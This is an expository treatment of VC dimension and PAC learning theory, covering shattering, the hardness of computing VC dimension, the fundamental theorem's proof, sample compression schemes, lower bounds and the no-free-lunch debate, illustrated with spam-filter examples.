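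The sine family has only one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension d is infinite. Its rules flag x if sin(2πθx) is positive. The class shatters the points 1, 2, 4, …, 2ᵐ⁻¹ for every m, because a single real number can store arbitrarily many labels. For any labelling, a suitable θ is the binary fraction with a 0 for each point to flag and a 1 for each point to pass, in order, followed by a final 1. Doubling x moves the binary point of θx one place to the right, so the first digit after the point, which decides the sign of the sine, is always the one belonging to that x. For example, to flag 1 and 4 but not 2, the digits are 0101, which makes θ = 5/16. The three sines are then about 0.92, −0.71 and 1.

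The number of parameters does bound the VC dimension d if computation is also limited. *Indexing* (2026) uses a theorem of Anthony and Bartlett for rules that a program can evaluate in at most t steps, where a step is an arithmetic operation, an exponential, a comparison or an output. With p parameters, d is at most a constant times t²p². Since the sine family has infinite VC dimension, no program can evaluate all its rules within a fixed number of such steps. Bounds for neural networks also depend on more than the number of weights.

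### Computing the VC dimension

Proofs by hand can establish the VC dimension of classes with simple geometry. For an arbitrary class, the difficulty of computing the VC dimension depends on how the class is represented as input.

A table of every rule's output on every possible input is often too large to write down, but a circuit that takes a rule's number and an input and computes the label can be much smaller. Schaefer proved in 1999 that finding the VC dimension from such a circuit is complete for Σ₃ᵖ, a class of problems two levels above NP in a standard hierarchy of difficulty. The problem is at this level because checking that d is at least a given number means deciding whether there is a set of that many points such that, for every labelling, there is a rule that produces it, whereas a problem in NP involves deciding only whether there is something that passes an easy check.

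Manurangsi and Rubinstein (2017) note in *Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension* that even deciding whether d is 0 is NP-hard in this form. Any logical formula defines a class of two rules, one that flags nothing and one that flags the inputs satisfying the formula. This class has VC dimension 0 exactly when no input satisfies the formula. Mossel and Umans showed that approximating d to within any factor below 2 is also Σ₃ᵖ-hard.

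A full table makes the problem easier. Since d ≤ log₂ N, an algorithm can test every set of up to log₂ N inputs, which takes about n^(log n) steps for a table of size n. This is far less than exponential time, but still impractical. For 1,000 filters and 1,000 messages, d is at most 9, and there are about 2.7 × 10²¹ sets of nine messages. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, point out a much faster case. If no filter flags more than 20 messages, then for any shattered set, some filter flags every message in it, so it is enough to check about a million subsets per filter.

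Papadimitriou and Yannakakis showed that the table problem is complete for LogNP, a class between P and NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely. Researchers also had a sharper result, that no algorithm could improve substantially on the exhaustive search if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held. ETH is the conjecture that the logic problem 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute ETH. The argument for the lower bound therefore rests on a false premise, but the bound may still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes of such results generally.

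A slightly weaker lower bound survives under an older conjecture. Foucaud and colleagues connect shattering to the problem of colouring a network's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes match:

1. Split the nodes into k groups, and create one point for each valid colouring of a group.
2. Include a rule for each single point, and a rule for each pair of points from different groups whose colourings are compatible.
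3. For every choice of three or more groups, include a rule that flags all the points in those groups.

This class shatters k points exactly when the network has a valid colouring. Any k points it shatters must come from k different groups, and the class has a rule that flags exactly two of them only if the colourings of those two points are compatible.

Foucaud and colleagues used groups of constant size. Splitting a network of v nodes into about √v groups instead makes the table's size exponential in √v. An algorithm that took n^((log n)^0.99) steps on the table would then solve the colouring problem in time exponential in v^0.995. That would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes as the replacement for ETH. The new 3SAT algorithms are not fast enough to refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

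Approximating the VC dimension from a table also looks hard. Always answering 1 is within a factor of log₂ N of the truth for any class with at least two rules. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a substantially better factor, assuming either a strengthened ETH, which is now known to be false too, or a separate conjecture about finding hidden cliques in random graphs.

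These results concern arbitrary classes. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) observes that they have no bearing on exact formulas for structured families such as intervals.

For infinite classes described by a program, no algorithm can always decide even whether d is finite. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proves this by linking the question to the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. For example, given a program to test, take the class of all rules that label each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with 0 or 1, where n can be labelled 1 only if the program is still running after n steps. If the program stops, only finitely many numbers can be labelled 1, so d is finite. If it runs forever, every labelling is allowed, so d is infinite. An algorithm that could always decide whether d is finite would therefore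 solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Caro also constructs a class whose VC dimension is 0 if a given system of axioms is consistent and infinite otherwise. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes elementary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that this class is learnable.

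## The theorem that ties VC dimension to learnability

The Sauer–Shelah lemma counts labellings and involves no probability. The fundamental theorem of statistical learning connects that count to learning. For a class H of yes-or-no rules, and under a technical condition described below, these five statements are equivalent:

1. H has finite VC dimension.
2. H has uniform convergence: for every ε and δ there is a sample size, the same for every D, from which on, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk and empirical risk of every rule in H differ by at most ε.
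3. ERM is an agnostic PAC learner for H.
4. H is agnostic PAC learnable.
5. H is PAC learnable.

Blumer and colleagues proved the realizable version in 1989. Krapp and Wirth (2024) gave a complete proof for the agnostic setting in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*.

According to the theorem, if any learner succeeds whenever H contains a perfect rule, then plain ERM does too, and it succeeds even when no rule in H is perfect. The last statement is therefore equivalent to the third, though it looks much weaker. If the VC dimension is infinite, no algorithm can give the engineers a PAC guarantee unless they assume something about D.

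The proof is a cycle of implications. Statement 3 implies 4 because ERM is a learner, and 4 implies 5 because an agnostic learner also works in the realizable setting. The step from 5 back to 1 is a lower bound, which the next section proves. This step works only if the allowed distributions include the hard ones, so Krapp and Wirth require the guarantee to cover every uniform distribution on finitely many examples. If the engineers knew that all mail consisted of the same 50 messages, any class would behave like a class of at most 2⁵⁰ rules and would be learnable whatever its VC dimension. The equivalence also depends on having only two labels, and it fails when the number of labels is unlimited.

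### From finite VC dimension to uniform convergence

The growth function can't go directly into the union bound, because the labellings depend on the sample. Also, two rules that label the sample identically can still have different risks, because risk depends on all of D. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's proof avoids both problems by introducing a hypothetical second sample.

1. *The ghost sample.* Imagine n further examples drawn from D, and write Rₙ′(h) for the empirical risk on them. Suppose the training sample is bad, so that some rule h has |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| > ε. The training sample determines this h before anyone draws the ghost sample, so h counts as a single fixed rule. By Chebyshev's inequality, Rₙ′(h) is within ε/2 of R(h) with probability at least one half, provided nε² ≥ 2. The two empirical risks then differ by more than ε/2. Hence the probability of a bad training sample is at most twice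 the probability that some rule has |Rₙ′(h) − Rₙ(h)| > ε/2. The new event involves only 2n examples, and the unknown risk has dropped out.

2. *Random swapping.* Pair each training example with a ghost example and toss a coin for each pair, swapping the two if it lands heads. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same D, so the swaps leave every probability unchanged. We can therefore hold the 2n examples fixed and calculate the probability over the coins alone.

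3. *The count.* On 2n fixed inputs, the class produces at most Π(2n) labellings. Rules that share a labelling make the same errors in both halves, so each labelling needs checking only once. The list is now complete before the first coin toss, as the union bound requires.

4. *Concentration.* For a single labelling, a pair affects the difference between the halves only if the labelling is wrong on exactly one of its two members, and the coin then decides which half gets the error. The difference is an average of n independent terms between −1 and 1, each with mean 0. By Hoeffding's inequality it exceeds ε/2 in size with probability at most 2·exp(−nε²/8).

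5. *The bound.* Adding up over Π(2n) labellings and restoring the factor of 2 from the first step gives

P( some h in H has |Rₙ(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4·Π(2n)·exp(−nε²/8)

If d is finite, Π(2n) is at most (2en/d)ᵈ once 2n exceeds d. The exponential factor shrinks much faster than this power of n grows, so the bound goes to 0 for every ε. The bound doesn't depend on D, so the same n works for all distributions.

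With d = 3, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.161, the chance that the coin flips put over 805 more of a given labelling's errors in one half than in the other is at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. There are at most 1.33 × 10¹² labellings of the 20,000 inputs, so the chance that any of them shows such a gap is at most 2.3%. Doubling the unrounded bound gives 4.5%. The engineers can therefore use a margin of 0.161 with 95% confidence, compared with 0.0136 for a single rule.

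Krapp and Wirth use the same ingredients but work with averages. They show that the largest gap between risk and empirical risk, averaged over training samples, is at most

(6 + 2√(ln Π(2n))) / √(2n)

which is 0.117 in this example. To turn the average into a probability they apply Markov's inequality, which divides it by δ. The margin then comes out at 2.34, which is vacuous. This does no harm to their theorem, which needs only some finite sample size, but nobody should plan data collection with it.

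McDiarmid's inequality gives a much smaller margin from the same average. Changing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap exceeds its average by no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), or 0.012. The margin becomes 0.129, which is also smaller than the 0.161 from the direct proof.

The same calculation also gives a bound for the filter with 1,000 real-valued weights, for which the union bound over rules gave none. Its VC dimension is at most 1,001, and about 9.3 million examples are enough for a margin of 0.05. That is close to the nearly 9 million that the union bound required for 64-bit weights, but the new figure does not depend on how the computer stores the weights.

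### From uniform convergence to ERM

The earlier argument that ERM comes within twice the margin of the best rule assumed that a best rule exists, but an infinite class may approach its lowest risk without reaching it. Krapp and Wirth allow for this by splitting ε into quarters. Let h′ be a rule whose risk is within ε/4 of the lowest possible, let ĥ be any rule whose empirical risk is within ε/4 of the lowest on the sample, and take n large enough for a margin of ε/4. The same three steps, each losing ε/4, put R(ĥ) within 3ε/4 of R(h′), and so within ε of the lowest risk. The engineers can therefore use any algorithm that reliably gets within ε/4 of the lowest empirical risk, even if it does not find the exact minimum.

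### Measurability

The proof uses the probability that some rule in H has a large gap. This probability is defined only if the event is measurable. When H is uncountable, the event may not be measurable, even if every rule in H is. Textbook proofs often don't mention this.

Krapp and Wirth call a class well-behaved if every rule in it is measurable and, for large enough n, two quantities are also measurable: the largest gap between risk and empirical risk, and the largest gap between the empirical risks on two samples. Their proof uses the averages of these two gaps.

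The condition is mild in practice. Every countable class satisfies it, and a computer can store only finitely many filters of a given size. For real-valued parameters, it is enough that H has a countable subset from which, for every rule in H, we can choose a sequence of rules that eventually agrees with it on each input. The age thresholds meet this requirement, because any threshold t is the limit of rational thresholds that increase towards it.

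Dropping the condition altogether makes the theorem false. In *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) constructed a class with d = 1 on which a learner that makes no errors on its sample still fails completely. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the class consists of a long chain of growing sets, plus the rule that flags nothing and the rule that flags everything. Because each set contains the ones before it, the class can't shatter two points. Under a suitable D, each set in the chain has probability 0, but the chain is so long that every measurable event containing the union of its sets has probability 1.

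The learner returns the first set in the chain that contains all the positive examples. Suppose the correct rule flags everything. If all n sample points lie in the union, some set in the chain contains all of them, and the learner returns a set of probability 0. That set labels the whole sample correctly but has a risk of 1, however large n is. Blumer and colleagues had a similar example but needed the continuum hypothesis, an assumption that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. Campos and colleagues use only the standard axioms. They do not show that the class is unlearnable, because another learner might succeed on it.

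Krapp and Wirth also assume more measurability than the realizable proof needs. Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, studied the event in that proof that some rule's ghost error exceeds its training error by at least ε/2. This event only has to be measurable after one adds all subsets of probability-zero events to the measurable events. Gupta proved that this holds whenever a rule's output is a measurable function of the input and the parameters jointly, which covers halfspaces and ordinary neural networks with real weights. Gupta also found a class that meets this weaker condition but fails the stronger one. The result does not extend to the agnostic setting, where Krapp and Wirth's conditions are still the ones to check.

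### Machine-checked proofs

A textbook can leave a measurability condition unstated, but a proof written in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step, must include every hypothesis it uses. Gupta's *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* is a Lean library of 354 theorems with no steps left unproved. Its stated scope for PAC learning is an equivalence of five conditions under the weaker measurability hypothesis.

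The prose that accompanies the code goes further than the Lean statement and lists nine conditions as equivalent. The ninth is an implication, not a condition on H: if H has finite Littlestone dimension, it is PAC learnable. (The Littlestone dimension is the counterpart of the VC dimension for learners that receive examples one at a time, in an order an adversary may choose.) *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* itself notes that the converse fails, since thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1 and infinite Littlestone dimension. Lean checks the code but not its description, so anyone relying on a formal proof should read the Lean statement.

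A second library, *FormalSLT* (Sneiderman, 2026), has a module on VC dimension, growth functions and uniform convergence. A third, *AI4SLT* (2026), covers empirical process theory, which studies how far sample averages stray from their expected values across a whole class of functions.

### Sample compression

For some classes, a few examples from the sample determine the learned rule. Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane are one such class. Suppose some rectangle labels the sample correctly, and we keep only a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest flagged message. The smallest rectangle around these four contains every flagged message in the sample. It also lies inside the correct rectangle, so it contains none of the sample's good messages. We can therefore recover every label from these four examples, even if the sample has 10,000 messages.

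A sample compression scheme generalizes this. It consists of a compressor and a reconstructor, both fixed before the data arrive. The compressor receives a sample that some rule in H fits, keeps at most k of its examples, and may add up to b extra bits. The reconstructor receives only those examples and bits, and must return a rule, possibly outside H, that labels the entire sample correctly. Neither k nor b may grow with the size of the sample.

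Littlestone and Warmuth introduced such schemes in 1986 and proved that any class with one is PAC learnable. Fix in advance which k positions in the sample the compressor will keep, and which b bits it will add. The reconstructed rule then depends only on those k examples, and the other n − k are fresh test data for it. If its risk exceeds ε, it labels all of them correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A union bound over the possible choices of positions and bits covers whatever choice the compressor actually makes. Write M for the number of ways to choose at most k positions out of n. Allowing for 2ᵇ strings of bits, the risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

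( ln M + b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / (n − k)

For the rectangles, k = 4 and b = 0. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln M is 33.7 and the risk is at most 0.37%. When k = 0, the compressor keeps no examples, and the formula reduces to the earlier one for a finite class of 2ᵇ rules. The argument extends to infinite classes because the compressor can keep examples.

A class with a compression scheme is therefore learnable and has finite VC dimension. Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether the converse holds, that is, whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. In 1995 Floyd and Warmuth conjectured that O(d) examples, at most a constant times d, are enough.

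For decades, the best compression schemes for arbitrary classes kept about d·log n examples, which grows with the sample size. Researchers found schemes of size exactly d for special families, including the maximum classes, which, like intervals, reach the Sauer–Shelah limit exactly. This suggested compressing any class by first enlarging it to a class in one of these families. Chase and colleagues proved in 2024 that this can't work in general, because for some classes every such enlargement has an exponentially larger VC dimension.

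Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) answered Littlestone and Warmuth's question with a compression scheme of size 2^O(d). Its reconstructor takes a majority vote among a short list of rules, each learned from a few of the stored examples. The list's length depends on the VC dimension of the dual class, in which rules and inputs exchange roles. That dimension can be close to 2ᵈ⁺¹. Gupta's *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* includes a machine-checked proof of the exponential bound.

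*Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) gives a scheme that keeps O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits. (Gupta here is Vineet Gupta of Google, not the author of the Lean library.) Cogentic, a multi-agent system running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, found the proof autonomously. The team asked it to resolve the conjecture or, failing that, to prove a polynomial or at least a subexponential bound, and gave it no hints about the method. Its first scheme had size about d¹⁶, ignoring logarithms. It lowered the exponent to 6, 3 and finally 2, at a total cost of about $344. The researchers then simplified the proof and connected it to earlier work.

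### How the new scheme works

The new scheme also ends in a vote, but it avoids the dual class by specifying the voters differently. The compressor and reconstructor share an arbitrary order of the rules in H, fixed in advance. H can be assumed finite here. The compressor stores a set W of sample points without their labels. Rules that agree on all of W form a cell, and each cell's representative, its first rule in the shared order, is a voter. The reconstructor can determine the voters from W alone, and there are at most (|W| + 1)ᵈ of them by the Sauer–Shelah lemma.

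Suppose some weighting of the representatives puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong label at every sample point. The compressor starts with equal weights. In each of O(d log d) rounds, it finds the sample point where the most weight is on the wrong label, stores that point with its label, and reduces the weight of the representatives that got it wrong. By a standard result about such updates, the average of the weights over all rounds gives a vote that is right on the whole sample. The reconstructor uses the extra bits to put the stored points in order and repeats the same updates, so the compressor does not need to transmit the weights.

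The hard part is choosing W so that a suitable weighting exists. The compressor begins with W empty and all the weight on one rule that fits the sample. That rule may come late in the order, in which case it represents nothing. Each round therefore has two stages:

1. The compressor moves weight within each cell towards earlier rules, letting the share of wrong weight at any sample point rise by a small fixed step. A two-player game, in which the player who draws the earlier rule wins, determines how to move it.
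2. The compressor adds sample points to W, which splits the cells. It takes them from a distribution under which two rules in the same cell disagree more often the more weight lies between them in the order.

If the representatives now hold at least a quarter of the weight, the process stops. By design, the share of wrong weight is still at most 1/16 at every point, so among the representatives alone it is at most a quarter, as required. If they hold less than a quarter, the entropy of the weight, which measures how evenly it is spread over the cells, has risen by at least 1/128 of a bit. Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of cells, and that logarithm is at most d·log₂(|W| + 1), so the process must stop within O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) points, apart from a larger final batch, and the total is O(d² log² d).

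This result describes how the number of stored points grows with d. With the constants in the proof, the bound at d = 3 is over 43 billion points. The theorem also doesn't limit the time compression or reconstruction takes. The uniform-convergence bounds are far better for choosing a sample size, and compression is useful mainly for classes such as the rectangles, where someone has found a small scheme by hand.

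Whether O(d) examples suffice is still open. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that with a scheme of that size, the number of examples worth keeping would depend on the same parameter as the number needed to learn. Some classes require d examples, and no class is known to require more if the compressor may keep the labels. Pálvölgyi and Tardos found a class with d = 2 that needs three examples when the compressor can keep neither labels nor extra bits.

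The rule that Cai and colleagues reconstruct is a weighted vote and may not belong to H. Later the same month, Chernikov (2026) showed in *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* that there is always a scheme of size 2^O(d) whose reconstructed rule belongs to H. No polynomial bound is known for schemes with this restriction.

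## Lower bounds: how many examples no learner can do without

To complete the proof of the fundamental theorem, we still have to show that no learner succeeds on a class of infinite VC dimension. The same argument gives a lower bound, a number of examples below which every learner fails on some distribution. Any guarantee of success on every distribution with fewer examples is therefore false. A better learner or a sharper analysis might reduce the sufficient sample sizes given above, but not below this bound.

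### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose H shatters a set of 2m messages and the learner receives m examples. By the no-free-lunch theorem, every learner then has a distribution D on which some rule in H has risk 0 but the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, proves this by labelling the messages at random:

1. Let D draw messages uniformly from the 2m, and toss a fair coin for the label of each one. Because H shatters the set, some rule in H fits whatever labels come up.
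2. The sample contains at most m different messages, so a new message is missing from it with probability at least 1/2.
3. The coins are independent, so the sample carries no information about the label of a missing message. The learner gets that label wrong with probability 1/2, whatever it predicts.
4. Averaged over the coin tosses, the expected risk is therefore at least 1/4. At least one labelling must do as badly as the average, and that labelling gives the required D.

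D depends on the learner and on m. Zhang (2019) points out in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity* that no single D defeats every learner, because some learner always returns the best rule for that D.

The learner's expected risk is at least 1/4, so its risk must be high on more than a few very unlucky samples. If the risk exceeds 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p is at least 1/7. A class of infinite VC dimension shatters some set of 2m points for every m, so no sample size works for all distributions when ε = 1/8 and δ is below 1/7. The class is therefore not PAC learnable, even by learners that use randomness, have unlimited computing time or return rules outside H.

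### Rare messages

The no-free-lunch theorem covers samples of up to d/2 examples, whatever ε is. In 1988 Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved a bound that grows as ε shrinks, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. If d ≥ 2, ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least

(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples, even in the realizable setting. The proof hides the unknown labels among rare messages. Out of d shattered messages, one has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. Most examples just repeat the common message. A sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples includes (d − 1)/4 rare ones on average, and with probability over 7% it misses at least half of the rare messages.

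On such a sample, the coin argument gives an expected risk of at least a quarter of 8ε, which is 2ε. The rare messages contribute at most 8ε, so the risk exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of failure above 1%.

Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, improved the bound to (d − 1)/(12ε), for δ up to 1/20. For the filter with 1,000 real-valued weights, d is 1,001, so ε = 0.01 requires more than 8,300 examples. If a vendor claims that 2,000 are enough for 99% accuracy with 95% confidence, on any mail for which a perfect filter of this kind exists, the engineers can reject the claim without looking at the algorithm. A correct claim for 2,000 examples would need an assumption about the mail or a smaller class of filters.

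High confidence requires many examples even when there are only two possible rules. Suppose the rules agree on one message and disagree on another, and the disputed message makes up just over 1% of mail. A sample of n examples misses that message with probability about 0.99ⁿ, and the learner must then guess. For at least one of the two rules, it fails at least half the time when it guesses. Reducing the overall failure rate to one in a million takes about 1,300 examples. The finite-class formula gave 2,073 as sufficient for 1,000 filters, so no improvement could reduce that number by more than about 37%.

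Together, these arguments give a lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) gives a learner that matches this bound up to a constant factor. Constant factors can still matter to engineers. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that the finite-class sample size has the optimal order for conjunctions, but with 20 features, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the finite-class formula gives 2,497 examples, while the lower bounds above give only about 230.

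### Biased coins

In the agnostic setting, a lower bound of order 1/ε² holds even when there is only one message to classify. Suppose either 50.5% or 49.5% of its copies are bad, and the learner must decide whether to flag it. The wrong decision raises the risk by one percentage point. As in the earlier comparison of two filters, the expected gap between the two label counts, n/100 after n examples, must exceed the random fluctuations. No method beats following the majority label in the sample, and the majority is right 95% of the time only after about 27,000 examples. In general, telling the two cases apart takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² examples.

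With d shattered messages, D can give each its own biased coin. Tosses for one message are no help with another, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² examples for each message, or d/ε² in total. Zhang combines the two arguments. For ε and δ below 1/8, every learner has a distribution on which

( d/200 + ln(1/(16δ)) ) / (16ε²)

examples leave it with an excess risk above ε with probability at least δ.

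These constants are far from sharp. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, found the exact one for expected excess risk. When n is much larger than d, every learner has a distribution on which its expected excess risk is at least about

0.17·√(d/n)

The constant comes from choosing the bias that maximizes the learner's expected excess risk. Mistakes about nearly fair coins add little risk, and strongly biased coins are easy to identify. With 289 examples per message, the worst coins land heads 52.2% or 47.8% of the time. The learner misjudges about 23% of them, and each mistake adds 4.4 percentage points of error on that message, so the average excess risk is about 1%. For the filter with d = 1,001, guaranteeing an expected excess risk of at most 1% on every distribution therefore takes at least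 about 289,000 examples.

Published lower bounds also need checking. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives an agnostic lower bound of 8d/ε². Kontorovich and Pinelis found a mistake in the calculation and report that the proof yields d/(512ε²), which is 4,096 times smaller.

In the coin constructions, even the best rule is wrong almost half the time. Devroye and Lugosi's lower bound on expected excess risk is of order √(Ld/n) for large n, where L is the lowest risk in the class. The bound is about a fifth as large at L = 2% as it is when L is near 50%. A guarantee that needs far fewer than d/ε² examples may therefore be correct if it assumes that some rule in the class has low risk.

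### Wolpert's theorem and the problem of induction

In the 1990s Wolpert published a different result under the name "no free lunch". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with a small example that can also be applied to mail. With three yes-or-no features, there are eight possible messages. If the sample contains six of them, the other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever a learner predicts, it gets both labels right in one of the four cases, one right in two and neither right in one. Every learner's error on the unseen messages, averaged over the four labellings, is therefore 1/2.

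Wolpert's general theorem averages in this way over all possible distributions, weighting them equally, and counts only errors outside the sample. He concluded that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". Cross-validation, which picks the rule that does best on held-out examples, would then be no better justified than picking the rule that does worst.

The textbook proof also averages over random labels, but only to show that a bad labelling exists. It makes no assumption about how likely that labelling is. Wolpert's conclusion depends on weighting all labellings equally, and Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this makes learning impossible by assumption. Equal weights amount to assuming that a fair coin decides every unseen label, however many examples the learner has seen.

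Wolpert replied that other weights could just as well favour one algorithm as its rival, so anyone who prefers an algorithm must justify the weights that favour it. Several critics accepted this burden and argued that the real world is regular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't accept it, and think Wolpert has to explain why we should assign probabilities to possible learning situations at all, let alone equal ones.

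Without the weights, they keep the weaker claim that any algorithm that uses only data fails in some situation where another would succeed. Some algorithms can still be better than others. They cite Belot's results on prediction problems in which no learner is best, because every learner has a rival that succeeds everywhere that learner does and in other situations too.

The dispute bears on Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that logic can't show that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, and that appealing to past experience would be circular. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no algorithm can be proved to work in every possible world. But they point out that ERM takes both data and a hypothesis class as inputs, and that the engineers express their assumptions about the mail through the class. Relative to that class, ERM is justified because it comes close to the best rule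 available, while a learner that maximizes empirical risk does not. They draw on Sober, who argued that every inductive inference needs some assumption, but not necessarily the same one.

How far the No Free Lunch theorem applies depends largely on whether choosing the class counts as part of the algorithm. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert treats a scientist who selects among favourite algorithms as another algorithm, so the theorem applies to the scientist too. His argument works if the scientist's choice depends only on the data. It is weaker when engineers choose a class because of what they know about spam, though that knowledge needs its own justification, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge.

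VC theory can't provide this justification, because the VC dimension measures how varied the rules in a class are, not whether any of them classifies the mail well. Sutherland notes that if we take any function f and reverse every rule's output wherever f equals 1, the VC dimension stays the same. Age thresholds changed this way still have d = 1, and their guarantees are as strong as those for ordinary thresholds, however arbitrary f is.

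### Learning curves under one fixed distribution

A more practical objection is that the hard distributions are unrealistic. They also change with the sample size, because the rare messages become rarer as n grows. The theory of universal learning, described earlier, avoids this change by fixing D before letting n grow. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, in the realizable setting, every class with at least three rules has one of three optimal rates for the expected error: exponential, 1/n or arbitrarily slow. "Arbitrarily slow" means that the error still goes to 0, but for any learner and any rate, however slow, some D makes the learner's expected error exceed that rate at infinitely many sample sizes.

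Whether the rate is exponential depends on who can win a game between an adversary and the learner. In each round the adversary names a message and the learner chooses its correct label. The learner wins when no rule in H fits all the labels. If the adversary can keep the game going forever, its strategy forms an infinite Littlestone tree, and an exponential rate is impossible.

Age thresholds have VC dimension 1 whether ages and thresholds are whole numbers of days or any real numbers, but the optimal rate differs. With whole numbers, the learner can choose "pass" for the first message. This leaves finitely many thresholds, which the learner can eliminate one by one, so the optimal rate is exponential. With real numbers, the adversary can always name an age between two thresholds that are still possible, so the game never ends and the optimal rate is 1/n. Filters that add up word counts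 with positive weights and compare the total with a positive threshold also have an exponential rate, because word counts are whole numbers.

A second game distinguishes 1/n rates from arbitrarily slow ones. The adversary now names one message in the first round, two in the second, three in the third and so on, and the learner chooses a labelling for each group. If the adversary can continue forever, H has an infinite VCL (Vapnik-Chervonenkis-Littlestone) tree, and no rate holds for every D.

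ERM may be a poor choice by this standard. Suppose mail falls into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each rule flags at least half of one group and nothing else. If all mail is good, a learner that flags nothing until it sees a bad message never errs. ERM must return a rule from the class, and that rule may flag unseen messages in a group that still receives a noticeable share of the mail. Bousquet and colleagues show that ERM's error can fall arbitrarily slowly on this class, although another learner achieves an exponential rate.

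In the agnostic setting, Hanneke and Moran found that the same two games decide the rate, except that finite classes form a category of their own:

| Class | Realizable: error | Agnostic: excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three rules | Exponential | Exponential |
| Infinite, learner can win the one-message game | Exponential | Almost exponential |
| Adversary can prolong only the one-message game | 1/n | Faster than 1/√n |
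| Adversary can prolong both games | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

"Almost exponential" means learners can achieve e to the power −ψ(n) for any function ψ that grows more slowly than n, such as n/ln n, but no learner achieves a true exponential rate under every D. In the third row, a single learner beats 1/√n under every D, but the margin can be arbitrarily small.

Keeping D fixed as n grows doesn't always allow a faster rate. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 1998 result of Antos and Lugosi that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which the uniform rate is essentially the best possible. For every learner on that class, there is a single realizable distribution under which its expected error is above a value close to d/(2n) for infinitely many n.

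## Realizable or agnostic: the sample sizes each allows

Engineers planning a data collection must decide whether to assume that some filter in H is perfect. The best learners need on the order of d/ε examples with this assumption (the realizable setting), but can need on the order of d/ε² without it (the agnostic setting). For ε = 0.01, that is 100 times as many.

### Why the agnostic setting costs more

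As in the earlier comparison of filters with risks of 30% and 31%, the gap between two error counts has to exceed the random fluctuations. The size of those fluctuations depends on how often the filters disagree. Suppose a filter h has an excess risk of ε over h*, the best filter in the class, and the two disagree on a share p of all mail. On n messages, h* is right about εn more times than h, and chance moves this lead up or down by about √(pn). The lead exceeds the fluctuations only when

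n > p / ε²

Comparing all the rules in a class with confidence 1 − δ multiplies this number by a factor of order d + ln(1/δ).

In the realizable setting, h* is never wrong, so h is wrong exactly when the two disagree. Then p = ε and the condition becomes n > 1/ε, or 100 messages for ε = 0.01. In the agnostic setting, two filters can disagree on every message and still have nearly equal risks, such as 49.5% and 50.5%. Then p = 1 and the condition becomes n > 1/ε², or 10,000 messages for the same ε.

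### Zero training error and clean labels

A filter can label its whole training sample correctly even when the realizable assumption fails, because a class that shatters the sample can fit any labels. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 finding by Zhang and others that deep networks can fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels are completely random. Such labels violate the realizable assumption, since no rule can predict them on new data.

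If the sample is much larger than d, zero training error limits the risk but can't show that it is exactly 0. For example, a filter with a risk of 0.01% has a 37% chance of labeling all 10,000 messages in a sample correctly.

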